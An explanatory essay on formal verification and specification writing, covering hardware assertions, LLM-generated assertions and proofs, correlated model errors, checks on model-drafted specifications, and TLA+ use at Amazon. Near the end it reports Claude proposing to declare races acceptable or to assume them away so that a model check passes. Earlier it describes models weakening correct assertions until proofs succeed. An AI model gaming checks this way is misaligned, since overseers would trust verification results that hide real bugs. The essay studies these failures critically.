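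Beer and colleagues, who introduced vacuity detection, reported on its use in hardware verification at IBM. Typically, 20% of the formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs, a figure that *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes as independent industrial evidence. So in a field with automatic proofs, about one passing property in five could initially have meant nothing. These were not necessarily all mistakes, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous result as a problem. For example, a result may be vacuous because the circuit has a feature that this chip never uses.

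(The 20% is a share of all formulas checked, so its share of the passing ones would be somewhat higher if any formulas failed.)

A cover property looks for the opposite kind of evidence. Instead of proving that something always holds, the model checker looks for one run in which it happens:

```
cover property (@(posedge clk) req ##3 gnt);
```

If the tool finds a run with a grant three cycles after a request, the engineer knows that requests can occur and that the slowest permitted response is possible. If it proves that no such run exists, either the design never responds that slowly or an assumption is too strict. A cover property for "req" alone would show which is the case.

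Neither check shows whether the assertions are strong enough. Mutation coverage tests this by adding bugs to the design and counting how many make an assertion fail. If a mutation holds the grant signal high and the assertion still passes, then no assertion forbids a grant without a request. In a survey also quoted in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Orna Kupferman argues that vacuity and coverage checks "are essentially the same", because both repeat the verification on an altered input (the property for vacuity, the design for coverage). The result depends on which bugs the tester chooses, just as the score of a software specification depends on which altered outputs are used to test it.

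### Where the engineers' time goes

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. In the 2024 edition, debugging took 47% of verification engineers' time, more than any other task, according to Sigasi, a company that sells chip-design software. Debugging also ranked first in the 2010 edition, according to a post now on the Siemens blog.

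These figures cover all verification, most of which still uses simulation. They do not show how much time goes into writing formal properties, so the cost formula that fits seL4 cannot be filled in for hardware either. Debugging also overlaps with specification, because when an assertion fails, someone has to decide whether the circuit, the assertion or an assumption is wrong.

Most chip projects still have to revise and remanufacture the chip before production, despite more assertions and better tools. Only 5% of projects in the 2026 survey avoided this, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Harry Foster, who reports these results in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), warns against looking for a single cause, since chips now contain more processors, software and security features, so poor specifications alone cannot explain the decline.

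Researchers describe three demanding parts of formal verification. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) describes writing assertions from design documents as a time-consuming stage of chip design. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the high cost of building formal testbenches, which contain the assertions, assumptions and supporting code. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single hard property can take experienced engineers months. None of these papers measures the three side by side, but proving hard properties clearly still takes a lot of work, decades after proof search became automatic.

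### Helping proofs finish

A model checker that cannot finish a proof often returns a bounded result, for example that it found no violation within 100 cycles of a reset. Such a check would miss a bug that appears when a 32-bit counter overflows, after about four billion cycles.

The usual remedy is to add helper assertions, which are invariants that exclude unreachable states, like those used in proofs of distributed protocols. Even with automated search, engineers still had to find invariants whenever the tool could not.

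AI agents are now taking over much of this work. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) reported that language models, combined with a formal checker, found a valid inductive argument for 90% of its hardware tasks. Ding and colleagues tested larger designs, with up to 118,900 lines of code, on 587 properties selected because they were hard for existing tools. Jasper, a commercial model checker, proved an average of 3.2% of these properties across 13 families of designs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36.4% as an ordinary coding agent and 80.5% with AFRA, the researchers' own harness.

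That average weights every family equally. Almost half of the properties are in one family, where AFRA proved only 54%, so it proved about 64% of all 587.

AFRA makes two main changes to the ordinary agent. It lets the agent write extra code that records facts the circuit does not store in one place, such as how many packets are at each stage. This code may read the circuit's state but not influence it. AFRA also changes the feedback the agent receives when a proof fails.

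To see why the feedback matters, suppose the tool assumes that all the assertions have held for K cycles and checks whether they hold in the next one. It may start from any state that satisfies them, including states the real circuit never reaches. If a chain of three unreachable states leads to a failure, raising K above three solves the problem, because the chain is too short to fill K cycles. But if the unreachable states form a loop, a run can go around it for any number of cycles and then fail. Ruling out the loop takes either a new helper assertion or a computationally demanding requirement that no state repeats.

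AFRA therefore searches for such loops and shows them to the agent first. On tasks that AFRA finished and an earlier tool did not, the agent received about 50,000 tokens of loops per run instead of about 603,000 tokens of raw counterexamples. On the five families of commercial designs, a plain harness proved 14% of the properties, the extra code raised this to 37%, and the loop search raised it to 74%.

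AFRA took 88 minutes per task on average. Jasper could check the completed proofs for the ten commercial tasks AFRA finished in 1.6 to 21 minutes. On its own, Jasper had found no full proof of any of them in 12 hours. If these results carry over to other designs, hardware is only now reaching the situation that the bottleneck argument describes. Human experts still wrote the properties that served as the specification for the commercial designs. Ding and colleagues do not claim to automate the decision that a chip is ready, which would also require a complete set of assertions.

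### Assertions that language models write

Language models can draft assertions too, but their scores depend heavily on what counts as correct. An assertion may pass any of three tests:

- It compiles, meaning that it follows the rules of SystemVerilog.
- It is proved, meaning that a model checker has shown that it holds on a given design.
- It matches the intended meaning, so that it accepts and rejects the same behaviour as the requirement.

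The grant assertion with the wrong operator compiles. It can also be proved for any circuit that always grants after two or three cycles, even though it does not express the intended property.

Kang and colleagues tested whether models' assertions meant the same thing as experts' assertions. One of their three tasks used 79 expert-written assertions for common circuits such as queues and arbiters. Models received a description and the surrounding code, and a formal tool checked whether each assertion they wrote was logically equivalent to the expert's. GPT-4o's assertions compiled 91% of the time but were equivalent only 46% of the time.

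A looser score of 58% also counted answers that were stronger or weaker than the expert's, partly because the descriptions could be ambiguous. This can be too generous, as it was for a description requiring that data written to a queue eventually be read. GPT-4o started counting one cycle too late and left out "strong", the keyword that makes the read compulsory. Without it, the assertion can never fail, because the read might always come later. The answer still earned partial credit because the expert's assertion implies it, as any assertion would.

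AssertLLM, also from 2024, started from whole design documents instead of single sentences. It splits the work among several language models, which analyse the document, match its terms to signals and write the assertions. Its benchmark had 20 designs.

*ChatSVA* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more steps. It turns a document into a verification plan, then a list of features, then detailed checkpoints, and finally assertions, using small models trained for the last three steps. On 24 designs, it wrote about 140 assertions per design and detected 15 of 16 types of bug. Training accounted for most of the gain in function coverage, a measure of how well the assertions detect predefined kinds of bugs. Coverage was 82.5% with the trained models and 21% when GPT-4o did the same steps without them.

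*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave six general-purpose models the specifications of 83 larger designs. It checked each model's assertions on a correct version of the design, then tested the proved ones on 20 versions with one added bug each. A bug counted as caught if at least one of these assertions failed.

| System | Compiles | Proved on a correct design | Equivalent to an expert's | Bug detection |
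|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tested by Kang and colleagues | 91% | – | 46% | – |
| AssertLLM, rerun by Fu and colleagues | 99% | 63% | – | 7.5% |
| ChatSVA | 99% | 96% | – | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2, tested by Wu and colleagues | 95% | 73% | – | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by Wu and colleagues | 93% | 55% | – | 12% |

The bug scores of ChatSVA and the general-purpose models can't be compared, because the designs and bugs differ. But in the study by Wu and colleagues, the gap between proof and bug detection is large. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught only 18.5% of the bugs, even when the assertions from three runs were combined. All six models are now at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

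Coverage figures help explain the gap. GPT-5.2's assertions involved signals connected to 62% of the design's logic, but the proofs depended on only 22% of it. Suppose a long calculation produces a set of signals, and an assertion states that at most one of them is high. The whole calculation is connected to those signals, but if the last few gates guarantee the property, the proof doesn't depend on the rest. The assertion then wouldn't detect a bug earlier in the calculation.

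### How a proof can reward copying a bug

Suppose a bug makes the circuit grant requests after two to four cycles instead of one to three. The correct assertion, with "|->", fails on this circuit, while the incorrect one, with "|=>", holds. A test that scores assertions by whether they can be proved on the given design would therefore accept the incorrect assertion and reject the correct one. As with contracts derived from software, a model that reads the code can score well by describing whatever the code does.

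Benchmarks usually avoid this by using a design that people have already verified. A proof then shows that the assertion agrees with correct behaviour, though the assertion may still be weak. Engineers working on a new chip have no such design to compare with.

Another task in Kang and colleagues' benchmark shows how little a provable assertion may require of a circuit. Models received only the circuit's code and had to suggest an assertion, which counted as correct if a tool could prove it. One circuit had four states, S0 to S3, and GPT-4o suggested that S2 is always followed by S0, S1 or S3. This was true and earned full credit, but it only rules out the circuit staying in S2. If a bug swapped the conditions for moving to S0 and S1, the assertion would still hold.

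Tool feedback can make this worse. A model that revises a failed assertion until the proof succeeds may fix a mistake, but it may also weaken a correct assertion that had exposed a bug. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that SANGAM, a system that searches among candidate assertions, can favour weak, vacuous or wrong properties if the search mainly rewards success in the formal tool.

Fu and colleagues call the copying of design flaws "verification contamination" and do not show ChatSVA the circuit's code. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification with either correct code or a version containing five bugs. Among the 12 designs they examined in detail, the faulty code helped on some, including a small encryption circuit, apparently because the model noticed where the code and the specification disagreed. On two larger designs, a processor and a coprocessor, the model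 caught far fewer bugs with the faulty code than with the correct code. Wu and colleagues suggest that it followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

Design documents often omit signal names and exact timing, so withholding the code can leave these details missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend using the code to fill them in without letting it override the specification. For the grant requirement, the code can show which signal carries the request, but only the specification can determine whether the limit is three cycles or four.

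## Does a model-drafted specification only move the trust problem?

Someone who can't read temporal logic or Dafny will probably ask a model to write the specification as well as the code and the proof. The obvious objection is that the proof then shows only that the code matches the model's interpretation of the request. Suppose a user asks for duplicates to be removed from a list and wants every copy of a repeated number gone, but the model interprets this as keeping one copy of each number. It writes a postcondition with that meaning and proves that its code satisfies it. The proof is valid, but the program keeps numbers the user wanted removed.

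The proof still rules out slips in the code, such as a loop that stops one element early, but it can't rule out a misreading that the code and the specification share.

Even when a model drafts it, a specification is easier to trust than code. It is usually shorter, although the difference can be small, as with seL4 and xv6. People and tools can test it without using the code. If the specification and the code come from separate readings of the request, a misreading in either one should make the proof fail.

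### What a second reading is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much it matters that the readings are separate. Suppose the code and the specification each rest on a misreading in 10% of cases, and the proof fails whenever only one of them is wrong.

Suppose the code and the specification each have a 10% chance of being based on a misreading of the requirements. If the misreadings are independent, both are wrong in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. At most 1% go undetected, because two different misreadings usually contradict each other and some will be caught. If the code and the specification come from a single reading, they share any misreading, and up to 10% go undetected, as many as if nobody had written a specification.

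Real cases probably lie in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two readers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. If both error rates are 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × ρ.

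| Correlation | Both wrong | Proof fails | Share of successful proofs that hide a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, fewer proofs fail and more misreadings get through. A team that judged its process by how smoothly the proofs went would think it was improving.

The calculation assumes that a wrong specification conflicts with correct code, but correct code satisfies a specification that is only incomplete. Suppose the specification for the duplicates request requires only that no number appear twice in the result. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4] satisfy it, so code based on either reading passes. If half of the wrong specifications are only too weak, 5% of all cases end with a valid proof of a weak theorem, however independent the readings were.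 The code is correct in most of these cases, but Goldweber and colleagues point out that a later change could introduce a bug and the proof would still succeed.

### How often models make the same mistake

Human programmers don't make independent mistakes either. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 screening tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 115 they would have expected if failures were independent.

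Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across vendors. If a model had made the same mistake in both the formal specification and the code, it could have produced a valid proof that the incorrect code met the specification.

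Extra versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

Extra versions help more when they come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, many of them small or old, solve 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the figure was 27% for three versions and 24% for five. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model for a second draft in different words is unlikely to add much. The failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a specification is most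 useful.

Having a different model check the specification doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether short claims were true, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25. They also read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better models may not solve this problem.

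These experiments concern programs, questions and factual claims, and none measured how often a model's specification and its code contain the same misreading. The nearest evidence is more encouraging. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex could solve most of the problems for which it had written a wrong specification, so its specification errors and coding errors often did not coincide. But many of its wrong specifications were wrong only because they were too permissive, so correct code would still satisfy them.

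### Tests and altered outputs

A proof can't expose a weak specification, so the specification has to be checked another way. The easiest way is to try it on examples, including deliberately wrong outputs that it ought to reject. Property-based testing does this with large numbers of automatically generated cases. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reported that this old technique found faults in model-written Lean specifications better than symbolic methods, which try to prove or refute properties of the specification. In the post's tests, the technique also flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak, so having a person write the specification instead of a model would not remove the problem.

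Another option is to alter the program, as mutation coverage does for hardware. *MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to Dafny code and looks for altered programs that still verify against the specification.

Tests take little computing time, but someone has to know the right outputs. If a model supplies those outputs, as in VeriSpecGen, they may rest on the same misreading as the specification. In the duplicates example, a model that misreads the task as keeping one copy of each number will list [1, 2, 3, 4] as the correct answer and [1, 3, 4] as a wrong one, so a specification with the same mistake will pass every test.

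### Comparing drafts and translating back into prose

A model can also write a second specification from the same request, and a verifier can check whether the two are equivalent. Unlike a proof that the code meets the first specification, this check can expose a missing condition if only one draft omits it. Alternatively, a model can translate the specification back into prose for comparison with the original request.

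*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combined both ideas. Clover takes a program, its specification and a prose description, and runs six checks. One is the ordinary Dafny proof that the code meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three items from another alone, and Clover compares the result with the original, using Dafny for specifications, five test inputs for programs and GPT-4 for descriptions.

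The test set had 60 textbook functions, including one that returns the largest number in a list. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct versions when each check had one attempt and 52 when it had ten. It rejected all 240 versions in which the researchers had planted an error. On a separate set of 33 programs written by other people, it rejected nine, six of which were wrong.

The individual checks differed greatly in how many faulty versions they rejected. The table shows how many of 60 each one rejected, with ten attempts, when the researchers had weakened only the specification and when they had weakened the description too.

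| What GPT-4 reconstructed | Specification weakened | Specification and description weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, from the description | 60 | 30 |
| Description, from the specification | 13 | 4 |
| Code, from the specification | 16 | 21 |
| Description, from the code | 0 | 43 |
| Code, from the description | 4 | 18 |

Translating the 60 weak specifications back into prose exposed only 13 of them, while writing new specifications and formally comparing them with the weak ones exposed all 60. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 tended to accept two descriptions as matching unless they contradicted each other, so it often missed omissions. A newer model would probably do better, but people have a similar difficulty when the prose stays close to the original wording, as in Bayat and colleagues' translations of "until".

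In the last column, the code was still correct, so a description based on it contained details that the weakened description lacked. If all three items are wrong in the same way, no such difference exists. Sun and colleagues did not test this case, partly because three consistent items are a correct program for some other request, but it is the case the objection raises. They also required each description to determine a single result for every input, which excludes ambiguous requests. A model that prefers one reading of "remove duplicates" may repeat it at every step and pass all six checks.

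Clover requires little human work beyond examining the programs it rejects. With one attempt per check, it rejected a quarter of the correct programs.

### Proving expected consequences

A tester can also check a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it. IronSpec, Goldweber and colleagues' tool for Dafny, supports this. For a sorting function, the tester might try to prove that the specification rejects [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. If the specification requires only an ordered result, the proof fails. Since a failed proof may just need more hints, the tester next tries to prove that the specification accepts [42, 500]. If that proof succeeds, the specification has a bug.

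These proofs are usually easy because they concern particular values. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for variants of five small specifications, and 49 needed no hints.

One of IronSpec's two automatic checks looks for postconditions that ignore the input or leave part of the output unrestricted. It led to the discovery that the specification of a verified Amazon encryption library would accept an encryption method that always returned a single zero byte.

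The other check makes small changes to the specification, discards versions that are no stricter than the original, and repeats the proof for the rest. Suppose the specification for the larger of two numbers requires the result to be at least as large as one *or* the other, but the writer meant both. Changing "or" to "and" makes the specification stricter, yet correct code still passes. The original must therefore allow something that the code never does, such as returning 3 for the numbers 3 and 8. A person then decides whether the specification should allow it.

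With IronSpec, Goldweber and colleagues found ten bugs in the specifications of six verified systems, and the developers confirmed all ten. Three were in the specification of a blockchain protocol. One restricted an attacker's actions too much, while the other two allowed too much, one of them for honest participants as well as attackers. The errors had offset each other, so the safety proof succeeded until the researchers corrected the one that was too restrictive.

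Finding a bug in a verified file server took one to two hours, even though the researchers had not worked on the system before. Writing a full set of test proofs took a few hours to several days per system, depending on its complexity. The search for stricter specifications took up to three hours on 21 machines, and 13 of the 61 differences it reported were false alarms.

That search uses the code as evidence of what the developer wanted. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that it may report nothing if the code and the specification are both wrong. The hand-written proofs don't have this weakness as long as a person decides what should follow from the specification. If a model chooses the expected consequences, they may repeat the same misreading as everything else.

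### Questions put to the user

The remaining option is to ask the person who made the request. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) describes TiCoder, which turns an ambiguous request into a few concrete questions. A model generates many candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and asks the user about the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

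Lahiri's example is a request for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might prompt the user to confirm or reject [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. A user who rejects it has settled, without reading any code, that the result should not contain repeats.

In the user study, 15 people each completed three small Python tasks. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, although Lahiri's later summary calls them all professional developers. For each task, the participant had to find the correct program among five that the researchers had prepared. The other four contained bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Each person used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. One of these two asked whether a proposed output was right, and the other asked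 the participant to supply the output.

| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Participant supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load. Some of the benefit may have come from having fewer programs to compare, because correct answers left only three or four.

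One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, people might not have noticed the mistake. A wrong answer also removes the correct program from the list of candidate programs.

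A separate simulation used a reference program to answer questions in place of a user, so the answers were always correct. GPT-4's success rate on one benchmark rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no question and to 84% after five. A few questions can therefore resolve much of the disagreement among a model's drafts.

TiCoder ranks a test last if all the candidates agree on its result. This saves the user time, but if every candidate contains the same misreading, the tests that would expose it are also ranked last. A system that compared candidate specifications would have the same problem, so users would still need to supply some examples of their own.

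### Whether people notice a wrong specification

Asking users to approve the formal text itself is less promising. *STL* (2023) had people with and without training in formal methods judge whether systems that obeyed given temporal-logic specifications would behave safely and reach their goals. The study concluded that such specifications are not inherently understandable, and that its experts were too confident that people could understand them. Greenman and colleagues also found that even researchers misread short formulas.

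Reviewers also miss omissions in program specifications, as they did with GPT-4's contract for common elements and with some of the *VeriContest* specifications.

People seem to do better with concrete cases. In the TiCoder study, one proposed test expected a function for strings of lowercase letters to accept "Hello_world", and every participant who judged the test rejected it, though the capital letter made the error easy to spot. None of these studies measured how many incorrect specifications people catch when they review a mix of correct and incorrect model-drafted specifications for a realistic system.

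### Is the risk manageable?

The trust problem does move to the specification, but the situation has still changed, because people can compare a specification with other drafts, test it on examples and turn it into questions. It is less clear how much risk remains.

Kleppmann expects AI agents to help translate between prose and formal language. Some subtleties may get lost, but he thinks this "seems like a manageable risk". In the illustrative figures, if one reading produced both the code and the specification, a reviewer would have to catch nine out of ten misreadings to reduce undetected misreadings from 10% to the 1% that independent readings would allow. With separate drafts and a correlation of 0.25, catching about seven out of ten would be enough. Weak specifications would need their own checks, since no conflict with the code would reveal them. Whether the risk is manageable also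 depends on the system, because 1% may be fine for a photo album but unacceptable for an infusion pump.

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. This is compatible with Kleppmann's view if software can find the few points that matter and present them in a form the user can judge. But users must also know what they want and recognise it when they see it. Participants in the TiCoder study had simple tasks and could ask the researchers to explain them, yet half of those who had to supply the missing number got it wrong.

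Sometimes a published standard, rather than the user, is the final authority on what a specification should say. The C standard determines whether "nullptr" is a keyword, so anyone who can read the standard can find the error if the specification for the C compiler's keyword function leaves it out.

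## Specification as a way of designing: lightweight formal methods

People often discover what they want by trying to write it down. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the kill(0) bug in xv6 while describing the system call, before they tried to prove anything about it. The cost formula for seL4 counts specification only as a cost, but some of that effort is also design work. A team that has a language model write the specification saves effort, but may miss what it would have discovered by writing it.

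### Finding errors without a proof

Jackson and Wing (1996), in *Lightweight formal methods*, argued that most software projects should specify less and skip the proof. They put the cost of a proof at about ten times that of the specification, and thought that even the specification was often more than a project could afford. Outside safety-critical work, they considered it more realistic to look for serious design errors while these were still cheap to fix. Their approach is partial in four ways:

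- Language: the notation leaves out whatever tools cannot analyse.
- Modelling: the specification covers only the parts of the system whose risks justify the cost.
- Analysis: the tool looks for errors and may be unable to prove that there are none.
- Composition: several partial specifications cover a large system, although in 1996 researchers did not know much about combining them.

They chose this kind of analysis because they believe most specifications contain errors, which would make a tool that reliably finds those errors more useful than one that can prove a correct specification correct.

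Jackson later built the language Alloy along these lines. A designer specifies an operation by writing a logical constraint on what is true afterward, instead of listing its steps, and can leave open as much as they like (Jackson 2019, *Alloy*). A solver then searches for a case that breaks a stated property, up to a size the user sets, such as five objects of each type.

Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, puts more weight on the writing. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (2015), he argues that people do not know whether they understand an idea until they have explained it in writing. On this view, a specification is useful even if no tool ever reads it. Jackson and Wing disagreed, because they thought people could reason precisely without a formal notation and that only mechanical analysis was unique to formal methods.

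The disagreement mattered little in practice when engineers had to write a specification themselves before a tool could analyze it, but a language model can now write it for them.

### A lock that can expire

Suppose two clients, A and B, edit the same file, and a lock service is meant to stop them from editing it at the same time. Because a client might crash while holding the lock, the service takes the lock back after a time limit.

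A small model of this design has three state variables: the service's record of who holds the lock, and whether each client is idle or working. At the start nobody holds the lock and both clients are idle. The model permits three kinds of step:

- Take: if the service records no holder, an idle client takes the lock and starts working.
- Finish: a working client becomes idle. If the service still records it as the holder, the service clears the record.
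- Expire: the service clears its record of the holder, but the client does not find out.

The property is that A and B are never both working. In TLA+, the first step looks like this for a client c:

```
Take(c) == /\ holder = "nobody"
           /\ state[c] = "idle"
           /\ holder' = c
           /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![c] = "working"]
```

The symbol "/\" means "and", and a prime marks the value of a variable after the step. TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, tries every permitted step from the starting state, then every step from the states it has reached, and so on. The five states it can reach within two steps all satisfy the property. The third step can break it:

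| Step | Recorded holder | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody | Idle | Idle |
| A takes the lock | A | Working | Idle |
| The lock expires | Nobody | Working | Idle |
| B takes the lock | B | Working | Working |

The model contains no clock, so the lock may expire at any moment while A works. An engineer who had assumed 30 seconds is always enough would learn that the design's safety depends on that assumption.

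The failing sequence does not show how to fix the design. Removing the "Expire" step makes the property hold, but then a client that crashes while holding the lock blocks the other one forever. The property also holds if locks expire only when their holders have stopped working, but a real service cannot tell a crashed client from a slow one.

Another repair lets both clients work and has the file server reject outdated writes. The lock service numbers the locks it grants 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each client sends its lock's number with every write, and the server rejects any number lower than the highest it has received.

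The designer now needs a different property, for example that no client overwrites a change it has not read. A search of this model would find another failure. Client A takes lock 1, which expires. Client B takes lock 2 and reads the file. Client A then writes its change, which the server accepts because it has not yet received the number 2, and client B overwrites that change. If clients also send their lock numbers when they read, the server rejects client A's write.

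By this point the designer has decided what the lock is for, what the server must remember and which requests must carry a number, without proving anything or writing any of the real code.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used TLA+ since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) reports that seven teams were using it and that engineers had applied it to 10 large systems. On each system, it either exposed subtle bugs or gave engineers enough confidence to make the system faster. Engineers with no experience of TLA+ got useful results within two to three weeks.

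The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its methods for copying data and surviving failures, had already tested the code on a simulated faulty network and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data after a sequence of failures and recoveries, the shortest of which had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug.

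Another engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling an algorithm with a known bug, which had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the bug could still occur in another way, so the team had to design a stronger fix. The same engineer's next specification revealed no bugs, but writing it exposed several ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation, which is the kind of benefit Lamport has in mind.

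Newcombe and colleagues think that writing a specification changes the question engineers ask. Engineers normally design for the case where everything works and then try to imagine what might go wrong, but there are too many rare combinations of events to imagine. With TLA+, they first state what must go right, then describe each event the environment can produce, such as the lock's expiry, and use the model checker to check the combinations.

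A checked design does not guarantee correct code. Engineers at Amazon were often asked how they knew that the code matched the design, and they answered that they did not know. They also had no practical way to model self-reinforcing slowdowns, for example when delayed requests make clients retry and so add to the load.

### A specification that engineers can run

A later Amazon project checked the code itself. ShardStore, a 44,048-line Rust program, stores data on the disks of S3, Amazon's file-storage service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team specified it with reference models, small programs that offer the same operations as parts of the real system but work more simply. The real index, for instance, is an elaborate tree on disk, while its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in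 memory. The reference models total 450 lines.

The tests apply the same random sequence of operations to the real code and the reference model, and compare the two after each operation. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every release. When one fails, the tool removes the operations not needed to reproduce the failure. In one case it cut a sequence from 61 operations to six.

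For code that runs several tasks at once, the team used model checkers that try different orderings of the tasks' steps. One of the bugs they found resembles the expiring lock. A background task wrote new data to disk and then recorded the data's location. If a clean-up task ran between those two steps, it deleted the new data because nothing referred to it yet.

These methods stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so even 450 lines of specification contained mistakes.

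The reference models are short, but work on them and their tests took 21 person-months, with two specialists working full time for nine months and a third for three. The tests came to 8,422 lines. Engineers without training in formal methods have since taken over most of the maintenance, which Bornholt and colleagues attribute partly to writing the models in Rust instead of a modelling language. The method can also miss bugs. The tests missed one because they ran with such a large cache that the faulty code almost never executed.

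### Current practice, and how far to trust these reports

Amazon's code had more than 100 TLA+ models by 2023, according to AWS slides (2023). But Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. The learning time of two to three weeks reported in 2015 probably reflects how motivated the early users were.

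Many AWS teams now use P, a language that describes a design as state machines that send each other messages. This is closer to how Amazon's programmers already think about their systems. PObserve, a tool built in 2023, compares logs from the running system with the P specification, so teams can use the same specification to check the design and monitor the code.

Brooker and Desai also report gains in speed. By modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction, engineers found a way to reduce a commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without making it less safe. Brooker and Desai say such gains happen often because writing a protocol down formally helps engineers understand it better, and because cautious engineers are more willing to try a risky change when a tool can check it.

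People who introduced or promoted these methods at Amazon wrote all of these reports. None of the reports has a control group, such as a second team given the same number of weeks for extra design reviews or tests. DynamoDB comes closest to a comparison, because reviews, tests and informal proofs had all missed the bug, but it is a single case that the company chose to publish. Teams that tried TLA+ and gave up have less reason to write about it. The reports show that small models can expose serious errors that reviewers have missed, but not how often this happens or whether the same effort spent another way would have found as much.

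### What happens when a model writes the specification

Language models help with the notation. In June 2025 Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, tried Claude 3.7 on a range of tasks. According to *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025), Claude fixed syntax errors that baffle beginners, explained failing sequences of more than 20 steps, and translated precise descriptions of properties into TLA+.

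Claude was worse at deciding what to check. Most of the properties it suggested were trivial or tied to details of the code. When the model checker found a race between processes, Claude often proposed declaring races acceptable or adding a rule that they do not happen. For the lock, that rule might be that no lock expires while its holder is working. The model would then pass even though the real service was still broken.

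Wayne was more pessimistic by March 2026, after seeing what beginners produced with AI. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines an Alloy model for a system that imports security data. The model defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data are signed. It then checks that an import is not allowed when neither condition holds, which follows directly from the definition. The file did not compile, so nobody had run the check.

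The equivalent property for the lock would be that a client can take it only when the service records no holder. This repeats a condition of the "Take" step, so it holds in the broken design too. Wayne found such properties in almost every AI-written specification.

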